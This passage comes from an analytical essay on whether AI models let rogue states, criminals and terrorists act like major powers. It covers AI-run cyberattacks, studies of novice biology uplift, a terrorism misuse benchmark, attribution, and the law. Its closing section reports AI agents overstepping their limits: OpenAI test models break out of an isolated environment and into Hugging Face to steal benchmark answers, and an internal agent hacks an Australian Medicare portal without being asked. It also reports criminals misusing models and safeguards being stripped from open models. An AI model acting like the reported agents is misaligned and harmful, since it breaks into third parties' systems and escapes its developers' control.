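The evidence for this second reading is thinner. The Iranian and North Korean activity that Google and Anthropic described was mostly spying, theft, propaganda and repression, not attempts to disable essential services. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that AI-run attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The paper also reports that known campaigns had relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. A well-maintained network can still keep out many such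 attacks. But models have improved a good deal since March, and by December the best closed ones could break into AISI's hardest simulated network. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by several months, Iran and North Korea will have the same ability during 2027.

A hostile state can be too weak to match a major power in conventional war and still be able to harm it in other ways. North Korea could not invade Japan with a downloaded AI model, and the distinction between near-peer and rogue state is still a sound guide to how many ships and divisions a war against it would take. But that distinction is a poor guide to how much damage North Korea could do to an American hospital network. A planner who treats "rogue state" as a measure of overall strength would spend on interceptors in Alaska and postpone repairs to the hospital network.

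## Whether non-state groups can do what only states could

A criminal gang can download the same AI models as North Korea or any other government and use them to attack an American hospital network. American planners have usually treated non-state groups as lesser included cases, which is safe only while those groups cannot do what states do. States have had far more trained people than most groups, but AI models can now do some of those people's work. How much this helps a group depends on the kind of attack. Software can do nearly all the work of breaking into a computer, but it cannot grow a virus or plant a bomb.

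### Criminals working at the scale of a team

In the summer of 2025 a criminal used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including government bodies, health providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal demanded between $75,000 and more than $500,000 from each victim. Claude did much of the intrusion, helped choose which data to take, and analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. Anthropic concluded that one operator could now have "the impact of an entire cybercriminal team".

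This appears to be the attack that Tulsi Gabbard described to senators. It had nearly as many targets as the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic detected that September. But the Chinese hackers went after particular companies and agencies, while the criminal scanned the internet and picked whichever organisations were easiest to enter.

Anthropic banned the criminal's Claude accounts, built new tools to detect similar activity, and gave technical details to its partners. Account bans would not have stopped a criminal running an open-weight model.

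A less skilled attacker reached many more victims early in 2026. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, traced the attacks to a Russian-speaking individual or small group that apparently wanted money. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), the attacker used at least two commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls, devices that guard the edge of a network, in more than 55 countries. The attacks ran from 11 January to 18 February, an average of about 15 firewalls a day. At several organisations the attacker then copied the complete database of users' login credentials, and also targeted backup systems, as criminals often do before locking a victim's data. The attacker had so much custom software that AWS would normally have suspected a well-funded team of developers.

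The attacker was still a poor hacker. AWS saw no sign that the campaign exploited any flaw in the firewalls. The victims had left the devices' management pages open to the internet and protected them with weak passwords. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against organisations that had patched their software, and describe one victim's most important systems as "well-protected". When an AI-written plan did not fit what the attacker found, they could not adapt it and moved on to an easier target. The attacker also left attack plans and stolen passwords unencrypted on a public server, which let Amazon's investigators see the operation in unusual detail.

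Ordinary security measures and the attacker's carelessness therefore limited the damage more than any AI company did. AWS sells security services, so it has some interest in stressing the threat, but its account is unflattering to the attacker, which makes it more believable.

### The autumn of 2026

Attacks like these became common within months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reported in October that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites for about $50. In November, a single attacker based in Taiwan used AI agents to steal emergency dispatch records from Taipei and data from organisations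 in three countries, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). Google's researchers described another attack that month in which an AI system stole thousands of logins in under six hours with barely any human involvement (IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026)).

Low costs make more victims worth attacking. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in 200 ends with a victim paying. If each attempt takes $500 of a skilled hacker's time, the attacker spends $100,000 for every payment and has to choose rich victims. If an attempt costs $1, the attacker spends only $200 and can profit from attacking a dental practice. This difference helps explain why small and medium-sized companies were among the victims in the first five cases that Switzerland confirmed,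 in November. Attackers got in at four of the five organisations. Three of the five operated critical infrastructure, such as power, water or telephone networks, and the attackers breached two of those without causing major disruption. The Swiss authorities have not identified the attackers.

One of the limits on Amazon's intruder has also weakened since February. That attacker had to get round each obstacle personally and usually failed. By November, the Swiss agency was warning that agents change their methods when a defence responds, which leaves companies much less time to notice an intrusion. This fits AISI's simulated-network tests, where models became much better at long attacks during the year.

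The weaknesses that attackers use have changed much less. Britain's agency listed passwords that programmers had accidentally published, badly configured systems, and services with no login check. America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) similarly found that AI attack software let intruders use the same tactics on the same flaws, but faster and against more organisations at once, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, but it did not say how many or separate failed attempts from successful ones.

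The FBI's warning of 5 December covered this whole class of software, but much of the warning concerned ARTEX, a free program that uses AI agents to carry out attacks. Its developers released it in July as a tool for testing one's own defences, and attackers adopted it within weeks. GitHub, the site that hosted it, no longer carried it after 8 October, but copies kept spreading. One search covering June to November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet, 90 per cent of which first appeared after the program left GitHub. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

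State-linked groups use ARTEX too. Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, used it in an attack through ConnectWise, a software supplier. The group's agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations, and in several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Another China-based group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine of them.

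The state-linked groups and the lone criminals therefore used similar software in different ways. Storm-0940 exploited the trust between a supplier and its customers, much as Russia's hackers did in NotPetya, and chose targets that a government would want to spy on. Lone criminals mostly took what was easy. So far, AI has done more to replace the other members of a criminal gang than to give criminals the abilities of an intelligence service. This still matters to defenders because one person can now create as much work for them as a gang used to. The intelligence agencies had already listed ransomware gangs beside four hostile states, so the distinction between state and non-state attackers in this field was weak before AI agents arrived.

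### Two studies of novices in biology

An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack by itself, but a person still has to handle the cells and chemicals in a biology laboratory. Biological weapons have long seemed possible only for states to build on a large scale. In February 2026, two research teams published studies of how much AI models help beginners with relevant tasks, and their results appear to conflict.

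*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift, meaning how much more people could do with AI models than with the internet alone. All the tasks were written or done on a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered hard biology questions, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, worked on longer computing tasks, each in only one condition. Some tasks took up to 13 hours. Novices were right about 5 per cent of the time without AI and a little over 17 per cent with it.

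The study's main figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

- without AI: 5 ÷ 95 = 0.053
- with AI: 17 ÷ 83 = 0.205

The second figure is about 3.9 times the first, and rounding probably accounts for most of the difference from 4.16. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. The gain was large by either measure, although the plausible range for the odds ratio was 2.6 to 6.9.

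Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. This somewhat overstates the novices' advantage, because the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On many tests, the models scored higher alone than with a novice's help. Nearly 90 per cent of participants showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

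Novices who used AI scored slightly lower than the others on one long virology task. The researchers suspected that AI had less to add because they had given everyone the most important scientific paper for that task. If so, much of the gain on other tasks came from finding and interpreting published knowledge. The evidence from this task is weak, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

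In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without a teacher on tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 per cent), and five without it (6.6 per cent).

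The AI group did better on some smaller measures. On the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks, even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. That range includes both no benefit and a doubling, but not a gain as large as the one on written tests.

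### Why the results differ

The difference probably comes mostly from what each team asked people to do. The models don't explain it, because both teams used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

A mistake in a laboratory can ruin days of work, and a beginner may not notice it until later, whereas a wrong answer on a written test affects only one question. The models often recommended the wrong materials for the hardest tasks, and the novices did not know enough to catch these errors. They asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group did but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

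The laboratory trial was also too small to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not show whether AI helped a little or not at all.

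Small gains might still add up over a long project. If AI made each of three tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and success on each task was independent of the others, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7. The researchers estimated a factor of only 1.3 for the full sequence, with a range from 0.7 to 2.4. The gains did not multiply this way, perhaps because the same careful people did well on every task with or without AI.

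Both teams studied models that are now more than a year old, and better models might give better laboratory advice. Participants in the trial had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. People with more practice might have got more help from it. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case, partly because specialised biology tools had improved since the trial.

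Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real group. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and materials, and they simplified some of the tasks. Participants did not have to buy or build anything, hide what they were doing, or combine the separate steps into one project. A model might help a group with some of what the trial left out, but neither study tested this.

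The knowledge that written tests measure is already available for download. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. A government can no longer keep that knowledge from a group, but it can still make the materials hard to get and look for the purchases and premises that a laboratory requires.

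### What models will tell a terrorist

Most terrorists need very little scientific knowledge. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of attacks in the past decade, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, by the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian. AI can help these attackers plan, choose targets and write propaganda, if the model complies with their requests.

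Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use technology, launched a pilot benchmark at the United Nations in July 2026. The benchmark tested 27 leading models on almost 2,500 requests based on ways terrorists might misuse them. About a third of the responses would have given an attacker usable help, according to a launch notice from Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation. The models fully refused 57 per cent of the requests. In another 15 per cent of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it. The share of requests they answered ranged from 17 to 42 per cent, depending on the user's stated purpose.

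Open-weight models with their safeguards in place were not clearly less safe than closed ones. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest in the test. But anyone can modify an open-weight model, and two whose safeguards other people had removed complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

The benchmark has limits. The testers asked each question once and did not try again after a refusal, so a persistent user would probably get more out of the models. They covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on their own list. More importantly, they graded only written answers, and in the laboratory trial good answers did not turn novices into competent biologists. Tech Against Terrorism tried to allow for what people could find anyway by comparing the answers with the results of an automated web search. It judged that 15 of the 27 models produced at least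 one answer about weapons that went beyond public information. That is worrying, but a model needed only one such answer to be counted, and the result does not show that anybody could have used the information.

Real attacks are better evidence. Adam Hadley, who founded Tech Against Terrorism, wrote about the benchmark in *CTC Sentinel*. According to a notice of the article that WaterISAC, a security network for American water companies, sent to its members, his organisation's tracker has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant in a real plot or attack". The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths (WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026)). The count includes mass violence without a terrorist motive, according to the Deutscher Präventionstag notice, and does not show how many people would have died if the attackers had not used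 AI. An article in Small Wars Journal also describes a marked rise during 2025 in plotters who used AI to plan and prepare attacks.

A bombing in Delhi in November 2025 shows how hard it is to isolate AI's contribution to an attack. According to CSIS, Indian prosecutors allege that the main suspect, who had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, learned about explosives from YouTube and ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have made the bomb easier to build, but the suspect also had the videos, the al-Qaeda links and the intent to attack.

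### Efficiency or transformation

Hadley argues more broadly that AI narrows the gap in ability between small organisations and large ones. He says a few committed people with a laptop can now assemble abilities that until recently required an intelligence service, and that small violent groups can for the first time challenge much larger organisations, including states. If he is right, planners can no longer infer much about an adversary's strength from knowing that it is a non-state actor.

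Several researchers think it is an overstatement to say that AI lets non-state groups do what only states could. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) found that AI makes terrorists' propaganda and target research faster and cheaper, but found little evidence that it makes attacks more effective. In their view, terrorists have adopted new means of communication early and new weapons late because they prefer cheap, reliable weapons. President Barack Obama warned in 2009 that terrorists might cause mass disruption with a few keystrokes. Since then, nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, while terrorists have killed many people with knives and vehicles.

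Non-state groups can use AI to write more propaganda, but everyone else can produce more material too, and readers have no more time to read it. Jihadist groups may also lose authority with their followers if a machine appears to be speaking for them. Access to AI is uneven, and in Chad, which faces a severe terrorist threat, only 13 per cent of people use the internet.

Byman and Subrahmanian likewise expected AI's help with planning attacks to be "evolutionary rather than transformational". Terrorists have good reason to stick with what works, because failed experiments can expose their members or waste scarce money. Many attacks fail because the attackers are frightened, inexperienced or careless, and a chatbot cannot do much about that. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, found that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but the likelier ones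 only moderately worse. They added that small gains in efficiency can accumulate.

Glazzard and his colleagues also worried about overreaction. Fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and they thought a sober assessment of terrorists' capabilities might have made governments more cautious. They considered hostile states and organised criminals a more serious AI risk than terrorists, but judged in May 2026 that criminals' use of AI had not yet disrupted cybercrime very much. That was four months before the increase Britain's agency reported, so their caution may already be out of date for criminals, though not necessarily for terrorists.

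Hadley accepted most of their reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. If terrorists like tools that are cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, he wrote, they should like an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Nobody logs what its user asks, and no company can close the user's account. He also thought the critics were wrong to look for one decisive piece of information that turns a harmless person into a bomber. A model that answers questions for weeks can correct small mistakes, weaken a person's doubts and make a plan seem reasonable. Glazzard and his colleagues describe a man, arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, who had talked about his plan to kill the queen with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend, which gave him company more than expertise.

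His answer shows that terrorists can easily get AI, but the critics had agreed with that. They doubted whether AI helps terrorists kill more people, and his answer does not show that it does. The strongest models are also harder to access than he suggests. Kimi K3 needs hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips, and the smaller models that run on a laptop are much less capable. Hadley recognised this barrier but expected somebody in a permissive country to sell access to a model without safeguards. That is plausible, although a government could again pressure or spy on the service's operator.

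His argument about gradual help is stronger, and Byman and Subrahmanian partly agree with it. They expected modest improvements in the competence of low-level attackers, which they said would matter where lone attackers are already dangerous. The two sides disagree over whether many more capable amateurs would amount to a challenge to the state. Nothing in the record so far suggests that they would. A state can suffer 70 deaths from attacks by individuals and still hold its territory and control its armed forces.

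### What a group still has to find for itself

AI has lowered the barriers that consisted mainly of knowledge and labour, but it has done much less to help non-state groups obtain materials, develop hands-on skill or build the organisation needed to sustain an effort for years.

| What an attack needs | Cybercrime | Biological weapons | Terrorist violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge | Much easier to obtain | Much easier on written problems | Easier, but many attacks need little |
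| Labour | One person can do a small team's work | Little change at the laboratory bench | Less needed for research and propaganda |
| Materials | Computing power, cheap to rent | Still a barrier | Still a barrier for bombs, not for knives or vehicles |
| Hands-on skill | Less needed as agents learn to adapt | Still a barrier with mid-2025 models | Still a barrier under stress |
| Sustained organisation | Still needed for long campaigns | Still needed | Still needed |

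Aum Shinrikyo's failures and Stephen Biddle's work on armed groups both suggest that organisation is the hardest of these to replace. A model can draft a plan, but it cannot make members trust one another, keep an informer out or replace an arrested leader. The criminals in the Anthropic and Amazon cases avoided the problem by working alone or in very small groups. That suits theft and extortion, where a criminal can stop at any time and start again with new victims, but it would not suit a campaign to close a shipping route.

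States that sponsor armed groups have also limited what those groups could do. Byman and Subrahmanian expected governments such as Iran's to be careful about giving advanced AI to terrorists, partly because a group might use it in ways its sponsor did not want. But sponsors do not control access to open-weight models. The Houthis can download one without asking Iran, although they still depend on Iran for missile parts.

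Governments may also gain from the same models. Intelligence services can use AI to translate and search intercepted calls, and to connect records that analysts would otherwise examine separately. Terrorists have to hide from these tools even if they use none themselves, so AI could make large secret organisations harder to run and acting alone easier.

An attacker who is not trying to win anything might not need a group. The FBI now uses the label "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who want society to collapse and have few political aims. Most terrorist groups have supporters they do not want to kill, which is one reason they have shown little interest in biological weapons. Nihilists do not have that reason to hold back, so planners should pay close attention to any improvement in the laboratory advice AI can give such attackers, even though the 2025 trial found no clear benefit.

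For most groups, AI adds to what they already have. A lone criminal can do the work of a small team. A movement like the Houthis, which has engineers, revenue and territory, can use the same model to work on rockets, as a group in northern Yemen has already tried to do with Claude. A model that both can download may therefore widen the gap between them, although American planners classify both as non-state actors.

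## Attribution, deterrence and law: why it matters who the adversary is

An adversary's category also affects whom a government threatens in response to an attack, which laws it must follow, and whether it sends soldiers or police. None of this depends much on the adversary's strength, so the categories could remain useful here even if they no longer showed what adversaries can do, as long as governments can find out who attacked them.

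### Punishment and denial

Around 1960 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways of deterring an attack. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to hurt the attacker afterwards. It works only if the defender can identify the attacker, and the attacker has something to lose and believes the threat. Deterrence by denial means persuading attackers that they will probably fail, so the defender does not need to know who they are.

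The Department of War used both in its 2026 strategy. It wanted defences against China along the island chain strong enough that an attack "will fail and is therefore not worth attempting". It relied on punishment to deter drug traffickers, and warned them to take note of the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It also credited air strikes with making the Houthis stop shooting at American ships in 2025, although they attacked other countries' ships again in July 2026. It was vaguer about cyber attacks, promising better defences for the armed forces and "certain civilian targets", and unspecified ways to deter attackers.

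A simplified model shows how the two methods work. An attacker who weighs costs and benefits will go ahead if:

p × B > c + q × L

Here p is the chance of success, B is the value of success, c is the cost of an attempt, q is the chance that the victim identifies and punishes the attacker, and L is what the attacker would then lose. Denial lowers p or raises c, while punishment raises q or L.

Suppose a stolen database is worth $100,000, half of all attempts succeed, and each attempt costs $10,000. The attacker expects a 30 per cent chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $200,000. The expected gain is $50,000 and the expected cost is $70,000, so the attacker does not attack. Now suppose a downloadable model cuts the cost of an attempt to $1,000 and, by removing clues, cuts the chance of punishment to 10 per cent. The expected cost falls to $21,000, and the attack becomes worthwhile. The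 defender could make it unprofitable again by reducing the success rate below 21 per cent, without learning anything about the attacker.

The categories matter mostly because they affect L, which is large for a government, small for a ransomware gang in a country that refuses to extradite its members, and almost zero for someone who expects to die in an attack. If L is zero in the example, the defender has to cut the success rate below 1 per cent to make an attempt unprofitable, which few organisations can do. Good defences would still block most attacks but would not discourage people from trying. Cheap attempts therefore weaken both kinds of deterrence.

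### Tracing an intrusion

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack. Analysts rarely find one decisive clue in a cyber intrusion, so they look for several that point to the same attacker. When states, criminals and amateurs can all download the same AI model, that weakens some clues much more than others.

| Clue | What analysts look for | Effect of a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Rare expertise, custom software, flaws nobody else knew about | Weakens most |
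| Tools | Code or habits seen in earlier attacks | Weakens, because a model can rewrite code or imitate someone else's |
| Working patterns | Hours of activity, language, typing mistakes | Weakens, because agents work at any hour |
| Infrastructure | Servers, web addresses, accounts and payments | Weakens somewhat; attackers must still obtain them |
| Targets | Who would want this victim's data | Holds for careful espionage, less for mass attacks |
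| AI provider's records | Accounts and requests | Disappears if the attacker runs the model privately |
| Intelligence | Informers, intercepted messages, access to the attacker's own computers | Changes little |

Intelligence services used to stand out from most other hackers by their skill. The firewall break-ins that Amazon investigated in early 2026 looked like the work of a well-funded team but were not. Australia's signals intelligence agency expects AI to lower technical barriers for less experienced attackers, according to Digital Watch's *Australia’s ASD outlines AI opportunities and risks in cyber defence*. An analyst who sees sophisticated software can no longer assume that a state paid for it.

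Attackers could make their malware look like someone else's before they had AI. Three days after WannaCry began spreading in 2017, a Google researcher pointed out that it shared code with earlier North Korean malware, which turned out to be a good clue. Less than a year later, Russian military hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with a program made to look like North Korean work. Security researchers found the forgery within weeks, but this kind of imitation is now easier and cheaper.

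Human carelessness still helps investigators identify attackers. After hackers attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, the FBI's director, James Comey, said they had sometimes forgotten to hide their connections and had used internet addresses that only North Korea used. An automated system would make that mistake less often. Investigators can also trace attackers through payments and rented servers, though AI agents can move between servers faster than investigators can follow.

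Of the kinds of evidence used for attribution, intelligence depends least on the attacker's software. According to Dutch press reports in 2018, the Netherlands' intelligence service had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group and could watch through a security camera as people entered its offices. This access would have worked whether or not those people were using a language model. But few victims have such a source, and governments often keep the evidence secret to protect their sources, which makes their accusations harder for others to check.

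Closed models created a new source of evidence, which Anthropic used to investigate the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025. If an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, investigators have only the evidence that victims can see.

Wrong attributions also weaken deterrence. If a victim punishes whichever state looks most likely to be responsible, an innocent government gains nothing by holding back, and the real attacker learns to leave clues pointing to someone else.

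### What the law allows against each attacker

International law distinguishes attackers by their relationship to a state. When a state's own hackers attack, the victim state can protest, impose sanctions or take countermeasures (proportionate steps that would otherwise break its obligations to the other state). It can use military force only in self-defence against an armed attack, which governments usually define as one with effects comparable to those of bombs or shells. Most intrusions fall far below that level, and international law does not generally forbid spying.

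Proxies are harder to deal with because a state may help a group without being responsible for what it does. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken the law by arming and training the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. But the court did not hold the United States responsible for the Contras' abuses, because it had no proof that the country had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 a United Nations tribunal applied a looser test of "overall control" in a case from the Bosnian war. Under the stricter test, supplying missiles to the Houthis would not by itself make Iran responsible for each ship they hit.

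A downloadable model makes it harder to prove that a state sponsors a gang. Investigators used to have some reason to suspect a sponsor when a gang had tools that only an intelligence service could build. If the gang could have made the tools itself with the model, investigators need other evidence, such as orders or payments. Publishing a model also doesn't make its home country a sponsor of everyone who uses it, since China, for example, does not control the operations of everyone who downloads Kimi K3.

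A state may still be at fault for sheltering attackers. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that a country must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Governments disagree about how far this rule binds them in cyberspace, but the rule gives a victim some basis to complain about a country that tolerates ransomware gangs.

A group with no state behind it can still be a party to a war if it is sufficiently organised and the fighting is intense enough. Soldiers may then kill its fighters without first trying to arrest them, and the government may also put captured fighters on trial. Criminals are subject to ordinary policing, so a government can arrest them and ask other countries to extradite them, but its officers may kill only when strictly necessary to protect life. A government therefore gains a great deal of legal freedom by treating an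 opponent as military rather than criminal, and it can try to do so even if the opponent's capabilities haven't changed.

### How drug cartels became terrorists

On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the government to start designating drug cartels as foreign terrorist organisations. In February the State Department listed eight groups, including the Sinaloa cartel, five other Mexican groups, and Tren de Aragua, a gang that began in a Venezuelan prison. The listing made it a crime to give them material support and let the government freeze their assets and bar their members from the country, but it did not authorise military force.

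The administration then applied other legal categories to the groups it associated with Venezuela. In March 2025 Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua. The law requires an invasion or "predatory incursion" by a foreign nation or government, and Trump said the gang was acting with Maduro's government. American intelligence agencies judged in an April memorandum that Maduro's government was probably not directing the gang.

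In September the armed forces began destroying boats that officials said were carrying drugs. In October the administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with the cartels, which it called non-state armed groups, and that the smugglers were "unlawful combatants". By the end of the year the strikes had killed more than 100 people. On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Maduro in Caracas and took him to New York, where he pleaded not guilty to narco-terrorism charges. Officials described the operation as military support for an arrest.

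In ten months the administration had therefore described its Venezuelan opponents as an arm of a state, which the deportation law required; as a non-state army, which the strikes required; and as criminal defendants, which the trial required. The labels followed the powers the administration wanted much more closely than they followed any change in the gangs' strength.

The Department of War named Maduro among the narco-terrorists in its strategy later that month. He had led Venezuela since 2013 and had an army and an air force, so he fits poorly in a category meant for non-state actors. The United States had stopped recognising him as president in 2019, which helped the administration treat him as a fugitive.

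The administration argued that the drugs do as much harm as a war. The Department of War wrote that the drugs had poisoned hundreds of thousands of Americans, and that traffickers were "rightly designated" as terrorists because they had profited from it. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that destroying boats would stop the smugglers, which decades of intercepting them had failed to do. The administration called the cartels' actions an armed attack on the United States in the October notice. It could support the seizure of Maduro with a 2020 indictment and the precedent of the 1989 invasion of Panama, after which American courts rejected Manuel Noriega's claim to immunity as a head of state.

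Critics, including many specialists in the law of war, replied that selling drugs to willing buyers is a crime, not an armed attack. The boats' crews were not fighting American forces, so there was no conflict in which soldiers could lawfully kill them on sight. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called the strikes a violation of human rights law in October 2025. Critics also noted that fentanyl, which causes most American overdose deaths, comes mainly overland from Mexico. The UN Charter also protects Venezuela's territory whether or not Washington recognised Maduro as president.

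Capability mattered to some extent. Mexico's Jalisco cartel, one of the eight groups, shot down an army helicopter in 2015 and has thousands of armed members, so it is reasonable to call some cartels organised armed groups. But the administration mostly fired missiles at boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific rather than at the best-armed cartels. It also listed the "Cartel de los Soles" as a terrorist organisation in November 2025 and named Maduro as its leader, although Venezuelans had long used the phrase loosely for officers who took drug money. In the revised indictment of January 2026, prosecutors described it as a system of patronage instead of an organisation.

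In 2024 the US Senate's intelligence committee proposed a list of "state sponsors of ransomware", modelled on the list of state sponsors of terrorism. A president who wanted to use force against a ransomware gang could likewise call its members terrorists, and the spread of capable models would make it easier to believe that they threaten the nation.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026 an attacker broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then collected passwords and keys and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. An AI agent system carried out the whole operation. It took many thousands of actions from short-lived computing environments, and its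 control servers kept moving between public services.

Hugging Face's staff used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days from a log of more than 17,000 events. They still did not know who had attacked them, or whether the agents ran on a closed model with its safeguards defeated or on an open-weight model. They reported the break-in to the police, as they would have if the attacker were a criminal.

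Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, explains that OpenAI had been testing an unreleased model's hacking ability on 898 real software flaws, with its safeguards switched off. The model broke out of its isolated environment, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, according to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*.

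OpenAI at first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. Its later report, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, attributed the incident to misaligned behaviour, meaning that, to finish a hard task, models had used methods their developers did not intend.

Another OpenAI agent had already entered an Australian government website, but nobody knew yet. Somebody had asked the agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. The agent first failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency, then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and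 non-public data.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
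| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the cyber security coordinator know by this date |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

The public learned of the break-in 97 days after it happened. For the first 83 days, the Australian government had heard nothing from OpenAI, and its own agencies had not noticed the break-in. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing two days before the announcement, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Albanese gave the date of the break-in as 18 July, a month after it happened.

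The damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the data were not particularly sensitive. He was concerned that the agent "wasn't asked to" break in. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted unauthorised access to several government websites during internal training and testing. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026), the company named four agencies whose systems its models had reached.

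None of the three adversary categories fits these cases. Australian officials called the agent "rogue", but OpenAI is not a state, and planners did not devise the non-state category for a large company from an allied country. The U.S. Army's definition of a threat requires both capability and intent. The agents had the capability, but no person involved wanted to harm either victim.

Deterrence also works differently here, because an agent has no property to lose and no sponsor whose leaders Canberra could threaten. But the company that built it has money and a reputation, so a government can punish the company for carelessness. Australia is moving in that direction. *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), from the AI incident tracking website Bot Mutiny, describes the 18 recommendations that the government accepted in November after a quick review. Officials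 will consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI incidents and a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

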